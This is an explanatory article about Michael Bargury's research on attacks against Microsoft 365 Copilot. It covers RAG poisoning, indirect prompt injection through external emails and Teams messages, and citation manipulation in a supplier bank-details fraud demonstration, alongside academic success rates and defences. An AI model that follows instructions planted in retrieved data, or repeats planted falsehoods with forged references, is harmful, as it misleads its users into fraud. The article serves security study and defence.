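# Michael Bargury on planted content in the data that workplace AI assistants retrieve

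## How Copilot finds company data, and who can add to it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers an employee's questions using the email, chats, calendar entries and files that the employee can open. A large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, composes the answers. The security researcher Michael Bargury argues that this design lets anyone who can add text to the data Copilot searches, including outsiders, influence and sometimes dictate what Copilot tells its user.

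Bargury is co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, and was previously a senior security architect at Microsoft. Zenity sells security for AI agents (language models that can use tools to act, for example by sending email), so he has a commercial interest in the risk he describes. He presented the argument on 8 August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, in a talk called "Living off Microsoft Copilot". Schwartz (2024) covered the talk for the trade publication Dark Reading in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* provides the slides, the code and videos of six demonstrations, so others can check his work.

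Three of those six demonstrations begin after the attacker has taken over an employee's account. Copilot then speeds up work that the intruder could have done by hand, such as finding sensitive files or writing convincing emails to the victim's colleagues. Fortune (2024) pointed out this condition, and Bargury acknowledged it himself. A scorecard halfway through his Black Hat slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, lists "initial access" as a failure, meaning that he had not yet found a way in from outside. In the other three demonstrations he has found one, and the attacker needs no account or prior access. In one of these, Copilot gives its user an attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. Bargury's wider argument depends on these outsider attacks, which rely on how Copilot looks up information.

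### From a question to an answer

A language model on its own can't answer an employee who asks how many days of holiday the company allows, because its training data didn't include the company's policy. Microsoft's solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers.

Copilot first runs a search that combines ordinary keyword matching with what Microsoft calls a semantic index. The index represents pieces of content as vectors, or lists of numbers, and places them close together when their meanings are similar. This closeness is called "semantic similarity". A question about holiday can therefore turn up a document headed "Annual leave", though the two share no word. In Microsoft's own example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and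 the search widens to words with related meanings, such as "excited" and "amazed". Microsoft also ranks results by signals about the user and the people the user works with.

All of this measures relevance. A false statement about the holiday allowance is just as close in meaning to the employee's question as a true one.

Copilot then combines the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the employee's question and the text of the items it has found into one prompt, and sends it to the model. Everything the model sees is its context. The model writes an answer from the context, and Copilot runs further checks on it, for security and compliance among other things, before showing it. When an answer draws on business documents, Copilot attaches references where possible so that the user can verify it. The employee might see that the allowance is 25 days, with a link to the policy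 underneath.

### One stream of text

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a colleague of Bargury's at Zenity, worked out what the assembled prompt looked like and published the analysis in July 2024 in Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System*. Copilot put each file into the prompt as text, beginning with its title, file type and date of last modification, followed by a labeled excerpt. According to a second Zenity Labs post, *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*, emails appeared with the sender's name and address and the time of receipt. Messages from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting application, had much the same format, with an extra field for the sender inside the excerpt.

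Sharbat got this layout by coaxing Copilot into repeating its own input, and a model asked to do that can make something up. Most of the early attempts produced nonsense. After dozens of tries, Copilot printed the contents of a test file with its actual type and modification time, and a follow-up request using that output revealed the rest of the layout. Because the output matched real file data, Copilot is unlikely to have invented it. Microsoft may have changed the labels since 2024, but it describes Copilot as adding text from files and other content to the prompt, so the basic arrangement is not in dispute.

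The developer's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email all reach the model in one stream of text, and the labels that mark where each begins and ends are also text in that stream. If the email contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, and the model follows them. Microsoft (2025) uses the term in the same way, for injected text that the model "misinterprets as legitimate instructions", and gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to summarise a web page. The attack is "indirect" because the user, rather than the attacker, types the request into the assistant.

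Sharbat compared the situation with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a surname, between quotation marks in a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the surname early, and the database runs whatever comes next as a command. The attack works because the visitor knows which characters separate data from commands. Sharbat meant that Zenity now knew the corresponding separators in Copilot.

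Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection helps explain the problem but is a poor guide to fixing it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Programmers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised queries", which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it cannot read the data as a command, whatever the data contains. A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. A label in a prompt therefore lacks the fixed effect that a quotation mark has on a database, and only makes some continuations more likely than others. David C grants that clearer labels can make injection harder, but they cannot rule it out.

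This also means that an attacker doesn't need Sharbat's separators, though they help. A model may follow an instruction that doesn't imitate any label. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The applicant doesn't need to know how the recruiter's software lays out its prompts.

### Who can write to the data

Microsoft's main assurance about Copilot is that it acts as the signed-in user and retrieves only what that user already has permission to open. Microsoft adds, correctly, that this limits the damage from an injection, since an attacker working through an employee's Copilot can reach only what the employee can.

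But these permissions only control who can read data, such as the payroll file. They don't stop untrustworthy text from arriving somewhere the user is allowed to read, such as their own inbox. So it also matters who can put text where Copilot will find it.

**Colleagues** have the easiest route. Each organisation has a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and data. Microsoft builds a tenant-wide index from text-based files on SharePoint, its file-sharing service. It indexes new documents daily on sites that two or more people can open, and picks up edits to indexed documents immediately. Sharing a file through a link that anyone in the organisation can use adds it to the personal index of each user who follows the link, but not to the tenant-wide index. An employee with a grudge or a criminal with an employee's password can use any of these routes.

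**Guests** are outsiders, often contractors or clients, whom the organisation has given an identity in its tenant. They can contribute to the chats and files that staff share with them. Microsoft has recently made guests easier to add. It announced in *Chat with anyone with an email address* (2025), a notice to administrators, that Teams users in certain small and medium-sized businesses could start a chat with anyone who has an email address, and that the other person would join as a guest. The feature is on by default. Microsoft says that such a guest sees only what people share in the chat, and that the messages and files stay under the organisation's own security controls. These limits, too, apply mostly to what the guest can read.

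**Complete outsiders** can add data by sending it to a user. Six days after the talk, Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) that an attacker needed only one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, and that the victim did not have to open it. (RCE normally stands for remote code execution, where an outsider runs programs on someone else's machine; Bargury adapts the term to Copilot.) For example, if a user asks Copilot to summarise their email, Copilot has to read their messages, including any that a stranger sent that morning.

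Teams lets people in one tenant message people in another, and the recipient can accept or block a new outside contact. More surprisingly, Bargury found that Copilot could read such messages even when the user had not accepted them. He also reported that Copilot did not distinguish external senders from internal ones, and his slides illustrate this with a real Kris Smith account and a fake one. Sharbat's analysis suggests why the sender's identity had so little effect. The prompt included sender details, at least the name and for email the address, but only as more text that might or might not affect the model's output.

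Copilot's search still has to select the message after it is delivered, so the attacker must guess roughly what the victim will ask. Bargury thinks this is easy, because the wording need not match and Microsoft suggests ready-made questions to its users, with a summary of recent email first among them. That is true of generic requests, but guessing a question about a particular supplier or project takes more knowledge of the victim, or more luck.

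Companies can also add customer databases and IT support systems to the index, and Copilot then searches them alongside everything else. Bargury's demonstrations do not use this route. But customers often write the text in support tickets, so connecting a support system may let people who could never have shared a file add text to the index.

### What Microsoft has changed since 2024

The most relevant change is a setting that keeps email from outside the organisation out of Copilot's answers, which Microsoft announced in *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). (DLP, or data loss prevention, is Microsoft's family of rules for controlling where information goes.) When the setting is on, Copilot will not summarise, cite or otherwise use external email, but the messages still reach the inbox. Microsoft says the setting also covers agents that a company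 builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The block on external email appears to work. In Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), an independent test of the preview version, Copilot could not find a message about Google Payments that was still in the tester's inbox. The block applied to old messages as well as new ones, so the same question could get a different answer once the block was on. Copilot decides what is external by comparing the sender's domain with the domains the tenant has registered. This test is crude, because sister companies with separate tenants count as outsiders even if they have linked those tenants using Microsoft's own feature. Plenty of useful information also comes from outside, so Office 365 IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets such as executives.

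The setting is off by default. Microsoft began the preview in June 2026 and in November postponed general release from January to June 2027. In its announcement, Microsoft mentions only email, not Teams messages or calendar invitations.

For Teams, it is less clear whether Bargury's 2024 finding still holds. Microsoft still allows contact from all external domains by default, though administrators can restrict it to an approved list or turn it off. Microsoft now also blocks tenants that hold only trial subscriptions, unless an administrator overrides the block. In its guidance, Microsoft explains how users accept or block an outside chat, but not whether Copilot reads the chat before they decide.

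Two other Microsoft changes offer limited protection. *Protection against tenant-owned domain impersonation in Teams chat* introduced a warning, from December 2025, for users contacted by an outsider who imitates their organisation's domain. In the summer of 2026, *Stricter external access controls for federated chats* gave administrators tighter control over which outside organisations can take part in a chat. The warning goes to the user, who may never look at the message that Copilot retrieves. The controls could keep some messages from arriving, but only those from organisations that an administrator has thought to exclude.

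Microsoft also runs classifiers, models trained to detect injected instructions, over the material that Copilot handles to counter indirect prompt injection. It is less clear that they help against a document that states something false but gives no instructions.

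## How a planted document changes an answer

A document that contains no instructions can still corrupt Copilot's answer if it states something false about a matter that an employee later asks about and Copilot's search retrieves it. This technique, called RAG poisoning, involves placing content in a searchable store so that the search retrieves it for a chosen question and the answer changes. It differs from indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows an attacker's instructions. In RAG poisoning, the model answers from the documents it receives, as its designers intended.

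### Two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted text for the target question (the "retrieval condition"), and the model must give the attacker's answer when that text is in its context (the "generation condition").

To meet the retrieval condition, a planted text must rank among the texts closest in meaning to a particular question, because only those reach the model. Zou and colleagues set the number at five. It matters little whether the store holds thousands of other documents or millions, because nearly all of them are about something else. The attacker can also write the planted text to answer that one question, whereas a genuine staff handbook covers holidays, sick pay and parking, and nobody wrote it to rank highly for anything.

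The generation condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because RAG is meant to make a model defer to documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured this deference with genuine documents and no attacker. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the right answer had changed, and showed models a document from before the change. In a stress test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that the model had got right without one. Prompt wording makes a large difference. Among openly available model families, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37% when the outdated document simply appeared in the prompt. When the prompt told them to follow the document, those figures rose to 66% and 75%.

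Adding dates helped only a little. The larger models switched to the current answer almost every time when the prompt explicitly included the date the old advice stopped applying, but an attacker will not supply that date.

A planted text works best when it meets both conditions. On one set of questions, Zou and colleagues planted texts that matched the question but contained no answer. These filled all five places in the search results but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't specially written to match the question filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts written both to match the question and to make the false claim succeeded 97% of the time.

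### The next chief executive of Microsoft

Sharbat tried this on Copilot and published the test in Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* on 3 August 2024, five days before Bargury's talk. In his scenario, an employee called Jane Smith has fallen out with a colleague, Kris Smith, and wants Kris to believe that Microsoft has announced Tamir Sharbat as its next chief executive.

Jane writes a Word file to this effect, gives it the bland title "Microsoft Update" and shares it with Kris. Both have accounts in the same tenant, so Kris's Copilot includes the file in its searches, even though he hasn't opened or accepted it and doesn't know it exists. When he asks Copilot who the next CEO of Microsoft is, it names Sharbat.

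The file contained a false account of the succession, written to match the question Kris was likely to ask. It gave Copilot no commands. Sharbat closely followed the method of *PoisonedRAG*, which relies on false facts alone. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss such a file, so detecting it would require somebody who knew the claim was untrue.

Sharbat pointed out one limit of the test, which is that Copilot showed the source of its answer, and anyone who checked the reference carefully could see that Jane was the file's author. Jane also needed an account in the tenant, although Sharbat warned readers to remember the test before giving an outsider a guest account.

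The test has a further weakness that Bargury did not discuss. Microsoft had named no successor in August 2024, so the model had not learned a correct answer in training, and Kris's files are unlikely to have contained one either. Jane's document was probably the only source of an answer. A question with a settled answer, such as one about the holiday allowance, would have been a harder test. A single successful run also shows only that the attack is possible, not how often it works.

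### How often it works

Researchers have measured how often these attacks succeed on public sets of questions, mostly with Wikipedia as the store. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each question, they planted five short texts in a store of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The main version of the attack assumed that the attacker could not see the store, the search software or the model. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. With GPT-4, the attacker's answer appeared in 97% of responses on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 92% on MS MARCO.

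These figures are less alarming than they look, because the model had almost no true evidence to choose from. The attacker planted five texts, and the search passed five texts to the model. On Natural Questions, 96% of the texts passed to the model were planted.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) removed this advantage by allowing only one planted document per question, so up to four of the five retrieved documents could be genuine. According to the paper, a lone false document has to overcome models' preference for answers that several documents share and for answers that agree with their training. The paper's attack, AuthChain, counters both preferences by covering every element of the question and adding signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement or a recent date. It succeeded on an average of 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions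 across six models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.

One of the paper's smaller experiments used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, and varied the share of retrieved documents that were correct. Plain false documents misled GPT-4o 17.9% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 2.5% when three-quarters were. True documents are therefore good protection against plain false ones. They helped much less when the false documents had added signs of authority, which misled GPT-4o 55.5% of the time when half the documents were correct and 46.1% when three-quarters were.

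The attack also worked almost as well when the user's question was reworded. It was less effective when the question came at the end of a conversation on the same subject. With GPT-3.5, its success rate on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%.

Later results suggest that the reported success rates for single planted documents are too high. A 2025 benchmark tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks were much weaker on the expanded versions, though the defences still gave inadequate protection. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) reran AuthChain on GPT-4o and got success rates of 67%, 38% and 51% on the three sets, compared with the 88%, 84% and 81% reported in *One Shot Dominance*. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the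 attack.

Their study is also the best guide to more recent models. For each question, they planted one document of at most 100 words, and they compared several ways of writing it. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of three of these methods on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order, with no defence running.

| Model | Plain false claim | False claim presented as an update | Direct instruction |
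|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25 | 44 / 57 / 36 | 41 / 59 / 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40 | 82 / 91 / 80 | 92 / 99 / 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30 | 76 / 91 / 69 | 54 / 57 / 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35 | 60 / 49 / 46 | 34 / 35 / 43 |

Newer models were no safer, and GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, repeated a plain false claim least often. Presenting the claim as an update that made the correct answer seem out of date raised the success rate on every model, and most on GPT-5.5. This may work because the planted text states that the correct answer no longer applies. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a truthful statement of that kind made the larger models switch answers almost every time.

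In 2024, Zou and colleagues reported that false facts worked better than injected instructions, by 97% to 62% on Natural Questions. But in the table, instructions did better than false facts on GPT-5.2, and on GPT-5.5 the result depended on how the false claim was framed. A company therefore can't assume that either kind of attack is less of a problem than the other.

All three papers counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's responses by hand, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions dropped only from 97% to 92%, but the correction could be larger for models that discuss conflicts between their sources. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) separated responses that mention the false answer from those that endorse it, and found that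 the choice of criterion could change which defence performed best.

### From Wikipedia to company files

Attackers face more obstacles in real search systems than in most of these experiments. Real systems usually split documents into chunks and then use a second model, a reranker, to pick the passages that best answer the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many published attacks weakened substantially under these conditions. At the smallest chunk size, the best chunk of a typical *PoisonedRAG* document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, but it needed about 70% to survive reranking reliably. *Confundo* (2026) adds that real systems do not index documents word for word, and that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effect.

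This protection is unlikely to last. Nie and colleagues built an adapted attack whose documents kept 81% of their similarity at the same chunk size. In the main version, though, the attacker needed a model similar to the one in the target's search system. Splitting should also damage short texts less, and Zhurekbay and colleagues chose their 100-word limit partly so that a planted document would fit within an ordinary chunk.

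In another respect, company data is easier to poison than Wikipedia. The public question sets ask about facts a model may have learned in training, which the attack then has to overcome. A model won't have learned a particular company's holiday allowance. The correct figure may also appear in only one document, with no others to confirm it.

The same difference undermines the most promising defences. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences on six models. One, AstuteRAG, has the model weigh the retrieved passages against its own knowledge. With it, no attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded more than 12% of the time, but on the cheaper GPT-5-mini, false updates still succeeded between 52% and 77% of the time. Another, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from different groups of passages and then takes a vote, which left success rates between 3% and 44%. But a model can't compare a company's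 internal policy with knowledge it doesn't have, and a vote is of little use when only one document contains the truth. Dahal and Xiong also compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence, and found that defences could introduce the attacker's answer as well as prevent it.

None of these papers measured success rates in a working Copilot tenant. *One Shot Dominance* lists private stores with strict access controls among the settings it leaves for future work.

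### Is access control to blame?

The closest academic counterpart to Sharbat's test is *ConfusedPilot*, from the University of Texas at Austin. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) planted documents in a company's files and found it "very easy" to alter what Copilot told another employee. The name refers to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into misusing them. Jane can't directly edit the answers Kris receives, but she can plant a document that causes Kris's Copilot to change them.

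Their attack went further than Sharbat's. The planted documents combined false data with strings that read like instructions, which made Copilot disregard the correct documents on the same subject. The attack was partly RAG poisoning and partly indirect prompt injection. Its effect could persist after the attacker deleted the document, so removing a bad file may not end the problem immediately.

In a Q&A about the work, RoyChowdhury and colleagues deny that Copilot alone is at fault. They observed the same problem in systems built on other models, and they call companies' "improper setup of access control and data security mechanisms" the "main culprit". They recommend dividing data into segments, auditing and verifying it, flagging employees who may pose a threat, and filtering for injected instructions. One of the researchers, Mohit Tiwari, is also chief executive of the data security company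 Symmetry Systems, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it.

Bargury regards access control as a problem that companies had long before Copilot, and thinks that solving it would still leave them exposed to content sent from outside. In his Black Hat slides, the attacker gets in by sending a Teams message from another tenant. The attacker has no permissions in the victim's organisation that an administrator could remove.

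The two views apply to different attackers. Tighter access control helps against insiders, stolen accounts and guests because it reduces the number of people who can put a file where many colleagues' assistants will find it. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary of *ConfusedPilot* accordingly rates any store that takes data from several users or from external partners as a higher risk. Bargury's objection applies to email, Teams messages and calendar invitations, which an organisation has to accept from strangers. A rule that keeps external email out of Copilot's answers, like the one Microsoft began testing in 2026, does address some of these attacks. It is a form of access control, but it restricts what the assistant may read instead of restricting people, as ordinary permissions do.

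Even for insiders, access control explains less than the Texas researchers suggest. Nothing was wrong with the permissions in Sharbat's test. Jane was entitled to write a file and share it with a colleague, and Kris was entitled to read it. A company could separate the two employees' data, but people who work together have to exchange documents, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues concede that a perfect access hierarchy is hard to build. Within any group that shares files, only a check on the content would have caught Jane's file. Such a check would also be needed to catch the outdated documents that Ahmed and colleagues studied, which an honest employee with the right permissions might have left on the shared drive.

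## How a supplier's bank details were replaced

In Sharbat's chief executive test, a colleague with an account in the tenant wrote the planted file, which contained only a false claim. For the payment demonstration at Black Hat, Bargury combined a false claim with hidden instructions and sent both from outside the company. The instructions made Copilot cite a genuine company file as the source of the false answer, which made the fraud harder to notice.

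### From email to payment

The attacker starts by emailing an employee. The email contains instructions meant for Copilot and a short passage that gives the attacker's bank details as those of a supplier, TechCorp Solutions. The employee doesn't have to open the email.

Later the employee needs to pay TechCorp Solutions and asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details. The attacker has written the passage to resemble that question, so Copilot's search retrieves the email. Copilot then gives the attacker's account as the supplier's and cites a real file. If the employee trusts the answer and makes the transfer, the attacker gets the money without logging in to any of the company's systems.

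### What the instructions added

A plain false statement might have fooled Copilot, but it would have faced two obstacles. A company that pays TechCorp Solutions probably has an invoice or contract showing the right account, and in the *One Shot Dominance* experiments, genuine documents protected well against plain false ones. Copilot would also have listed the stranger's email as its source.

The hidden instructions dealt with both by telling Copilot to answer from the attacker's email alone and by controlling which reference appeared with the answer. The email also imitated the label that Copilot's software placed before excerpts from real documents, so that the model would treat the false passage as one of them. Sharbat's work on the layout of the prompt helped with this imitation.

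Much of the remaining text was a jailbreak, which is wording that makes a model ignore its rules. Bargury says this one was nothing special. In Zenity Labs' account, he estimates that if Microsoft blocked it, finding a replacement would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. He gives no measurements for this estimate, though the researchers did develop their wording by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. A criminal could do the same without alerting the victim.

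Adding instructions has a drawback for the attacker, because a security filter can look for them. Sharbat's file contained no instructions. The payment email did, but it still got past Microsoft's filters in August 2024.

### Why the false reference matters

The obvious way for an employee to check a bank account number from Copilot is to look at the reference. Bargury acknowledges in his Black Hat slides that "references enable detection", and shows malicious emails listed beside genuine search results. On the next slide, he says sarcastically that everyone checks references all the time.

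In the payment demonstration, even an employee who glanced at the reference would have been reassured. "This is still pointing to valid information that this victim actually created," Bargury told Schwartz. The technique, called citation manipulation, makes an assistant credit a trustworthy source for information that came from elsewhere.

Copilot could do this because of how it builds references. According to the slides, the application that displays the answer receives the information behind each reference, but the model is never given it. The model writes a short numbered marker, and the application displays the corresponding reference. The attacker therefore didn't have to forge a file or a link, and probably only had to make the model attach a genuine file's marker.

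The attacker changed the assistant's answer but not the cited file, so an employee who opened the file and looked for the account number would find a different one, or none. Citation manipulation works on people who check only the file's name, as many will, particularly if they recognise the file as their own.

Bargury says that Copilot also relies on references to apply sensitivity labels, which companies can attach to documents to mark them as confidential. An attacker who controls the references may therefore be able to interfere with the labels, although the payment fraud doesn't depend on this.

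### The attack in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In March 2025 it added the payment demonstration as "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The "insider" is Copilot, which misleads the employee from a trusted position while the attacker remains an outsider.

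MITRE divides the case into 14 steps and assigns each a technique (the method used) and a tactic (the attacker's purpose).

| Step | What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers found that Copilot indexes all incoming email, including unopened messages | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | They used Copilot to develop and carry out the attack | AI model access |
| 3 | They identified the markers that separate parts of its prompt | Discovery |
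| 4 | They identified the names of its internal functions | Discovery |
| 5 | They wrote a passage that the chosen question would retrieve | Resource development |
| 6 | They wrote instructions that overrode Copilot's own | Resource development |
| 7 | They emailed the employee | Initial access |
| 8 | They concealed the malicious part from a human reader | Defense evasion |
| 9 | The false passage stayed in the data that Copilot searches | Persistence |
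| 10 | The passage passed for an excerpt from a real document | Defense evasion |
| 11 | Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions | Execution |
| 12 | Copilot disregarded its other search results | Privilege escalation |
| 13 | Copilot showed a misleading reference | Defense evasion |
| 14 | The employee pays the wrong account | Impact |

MITRE calls step 9 "RAG poisoning" and step 11 indirect "prompt injection", so the case combines the two methods described separately in the previous section. It treats step 10 as a distinct technique, "false RAG entry injection", in which text inside one item is mistaken for another document.

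The breakdown shows defenders where they could interrupt the attack. Six of the 14 steps come before the attacker sends anything, and the victim's company has little chance of seeing them. The next opportunity to stop the attack is when the email arrives. If the email gets through, it remains a threat for as long as Copilot can retrieve it, which is why MITRE counts it as a form of persistence. The employee could ask the same question a month later and get the same false answer.

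MITRE's entry came out of a collaboration with Zenity, which also contributed many of the techniques, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation that the attack works. MITRE is more careful than Zenity about the outcome. Zenity's summary says the victim "unknowingly transfers funds to the attacker's account". MITRE writes only that there could be financial harm if the victim goes ahead with the transfer, and it classifies the case as an "exercise" rather than an "incident".

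### How much the demonstration proved

In this proof of concept, Bargury showed that an outsider could make Copilot give a false account number and cite a genuine file as the source, but he didn't report a real theft. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, noted at the time that the demonstrations were not evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, reached a similar judgement. Its monitor's entry, *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), classes coverage of the research as a "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but nobody had reported any.

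Bargury also published no success rate. His slides, Zenity's posts and MITRE's entry describe an attack that worked, but not how many attempts it took or how often the finished email would work again. Those figures matter because a language model can respond differently to the same text. The closest measurements are the success rates that Zhurekbay and colleagues found for planted instructions, but their tests used public questions and much shorter texts, so they are a poor guide to Copilot. They do suggest that an attack shown working once on video could have a fairly wide range of success rates. Even a low rate would be worrying, because an attacker can easily send another email.

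The attacker must also predict roughly what the user will ask. That is easy in Bargury's phishing demonstration, where a user asks for a summary of recent email and Copilot directs them to a malicious website. But an email about TechCorp Solutions is useless against a company that doesn't buy from that supplier, or whose staff look up bank details in their accounting software.

Copilot supplied the account number, but a person still has to make the payment. A company would have a good chance of stopping the fraud if it phoned the supplier, on a number it already had, before paying a new account. The attack is most dangerous where employees rely on Copilot's answer instead of checking with the supplier.

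### Microsoft's response

Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It told the technology news site The Register, in a statement that MITRE reproduces, that it was investigating the reports and "continuously improving" its systems to identify and mitigate such threats. Phillip Misner, its head of AI incident detection and response, told Wired that Microsoft appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems. Bargury called the collaboration very positive.

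He had also found that Microsoft was already trying hard to protect Copilot. He counted ten security mechanisms, which he told Schwartz examined Copilot's inputs, its outputs and many of the steps in between. None of them prevented the attack. He added that, as of 11 August 2024, Microsoft's separate security products didn't detect or stop it either. These included Prompt Shields, which looks for instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

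The ten failures sound worse than they are, because some of the mechanisms had other purposes. Those in his slides include blocking direct file uploads, limiting Copilot's internet access to Bing searches, and keeping web addresses and images out of its answers. The last two make it harder to get stolen data out of a company. The payment attack sends no data out and only has to show an employee a false account number. A filter checking Copilot's answer has little to distinguish that number from any other.

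Bargury's main criticism of Microsoft was that customers couldn't see what Copilot was doing. He called it a "black box" that companies could monitor properly only by buying another Microsoft product. The criticism is fair for this attack. An employee who had paid the wrong account would remember Copilot's answer and its reference to a genuine file, and neither would lead an investigator to the email. The criticism also suits Zenity's business, since Zenity sells this kind of monitoring.

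### The attacks a year later

Bargury returned to Black Hat in August 2025 with new demonstrations, which he summarised in his newsletter *Pwn the Enterprise*. Most concerned other agents, but two repeated the 2024 attacks.

Bargury also described a version of the payment attack against Gemini, Google's assistant. When the user asked for a supplier's routing details, the numbers that direct a bank transfer, Gemini gave the attacker's. The attacker could plant the content through an email or a calendar invitation, and Bargury considered every Gemini user vulnerable. He didn't describe a false reference, which had made the Copilot attack hard to notice, so the Gemini version may have lacked one. The attack is still good evidence that the weakness wasn't limited to Microsoft.

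The other repeat was on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which responded with a phishing link when a user asked for a summary of recent email. Bargury wrote that the previous year's attacks "still work today", but the Copilot video he listed shows only the phishing attack. His statement is therefore the only evidence that the bank-details attack still worked on Copilot in 2025.

It isn't clear how the attacker reached Copilot that time. The newsletter describes an attack through the calendar "rather than email", but the video's caption describes an email from an external account. Zenity's summary of the same research, *AgentFlayer*, mentions Teams messages and hidden instructions in shared documents. These could be different versions of the attack. The uncertainty matters to a company deciding what to block, because a rule against external email doesn't block calendar invitations.

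Bargury listed both repeats as "ticket closed" after more than 90 days, which doesn't mean that Google and Microsoft had fixed them. He wrote "fixed" for two other attacks in the same newsletter, on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and explained that the injection he had used no longer worked.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix for the payment attack since then. It has patched other weaknesses in Copilot, including a group tracked as CVE-2026-24299. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes the weaknesses in that group as ways to extract data and tamper with Copilot's long-term memory, which is a different problem from a false answer about a supplier. The preview setting that keeps external email out of Copilot's answers comes closer to a fix, because it would remove the attacker's message from the search.

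### A payment fraud with a stolen account

The security company Barracuda published a later simulation in August 2026, in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*. It looks similar but tests a different weakness. The attackers begin with control of an employee's account and use Copilot to create a rule that hides sign-in alerts, to identify the executives, and to write to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive clicks a link in the message, and the attackers capture the login session, which lets them bypass multifactor authentication.

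The attackers use the chief executive's account to ask Copilot for a refresher on recent financial emails. Copilot finds a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. It then helps them write a message in the chief executive's tone, asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank details. The finance team makes the change and sends the money. Another rule diverts the team's replies, so the real chief executive never sees them.

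Bargury's demonstration needs different defences from Barracuda's simulation, because Copilot gives false information to a legitimate user rather than accurate information to an impostor. Barracuda recommends preventing account takeovers and watching for signs of them, such as suspicious inbox rules, and it sells products that do both. Neither measure would have helped against Bargury's email, because nobody took over an account. Keeping external email out of Copilot's answers would not have stopped Barracuda's attackers, who wrote from real accounts inside the company.

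Barracuda acknowledges that its attack "is not fundamentally new", and that Copilot mainly made it faster and easier. Criminals were already breaking into mailboxes and redirecting payments by hand. Bargury's attack also ends in an old kind of payment fraud, but the employee gets the false details from an assistant they chose to ask, and never has to read, believe or answer a message from the criminal.

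## Does any data an agent reads become an instruction channel?

The instructions in Bargury's payment email made Copilot ignore the company's own records and show a misleading reference. He argues that outsiders can take over any useful AI application this way, because it has to read data and its model can mistake that data for instructions.

### The argument

In the post for Zenity Labs that followed his 2024 talk, Bargury starts from remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of software flaw. He gives it three conditions: an outsider can get data into a program, the program runs that data as code, and the code can do something harmful, such as stealing files or deleting a record. Remote copilot execution, which he writes as ~RCE, changes only the second condition, so that a language model treats the data as instructions.

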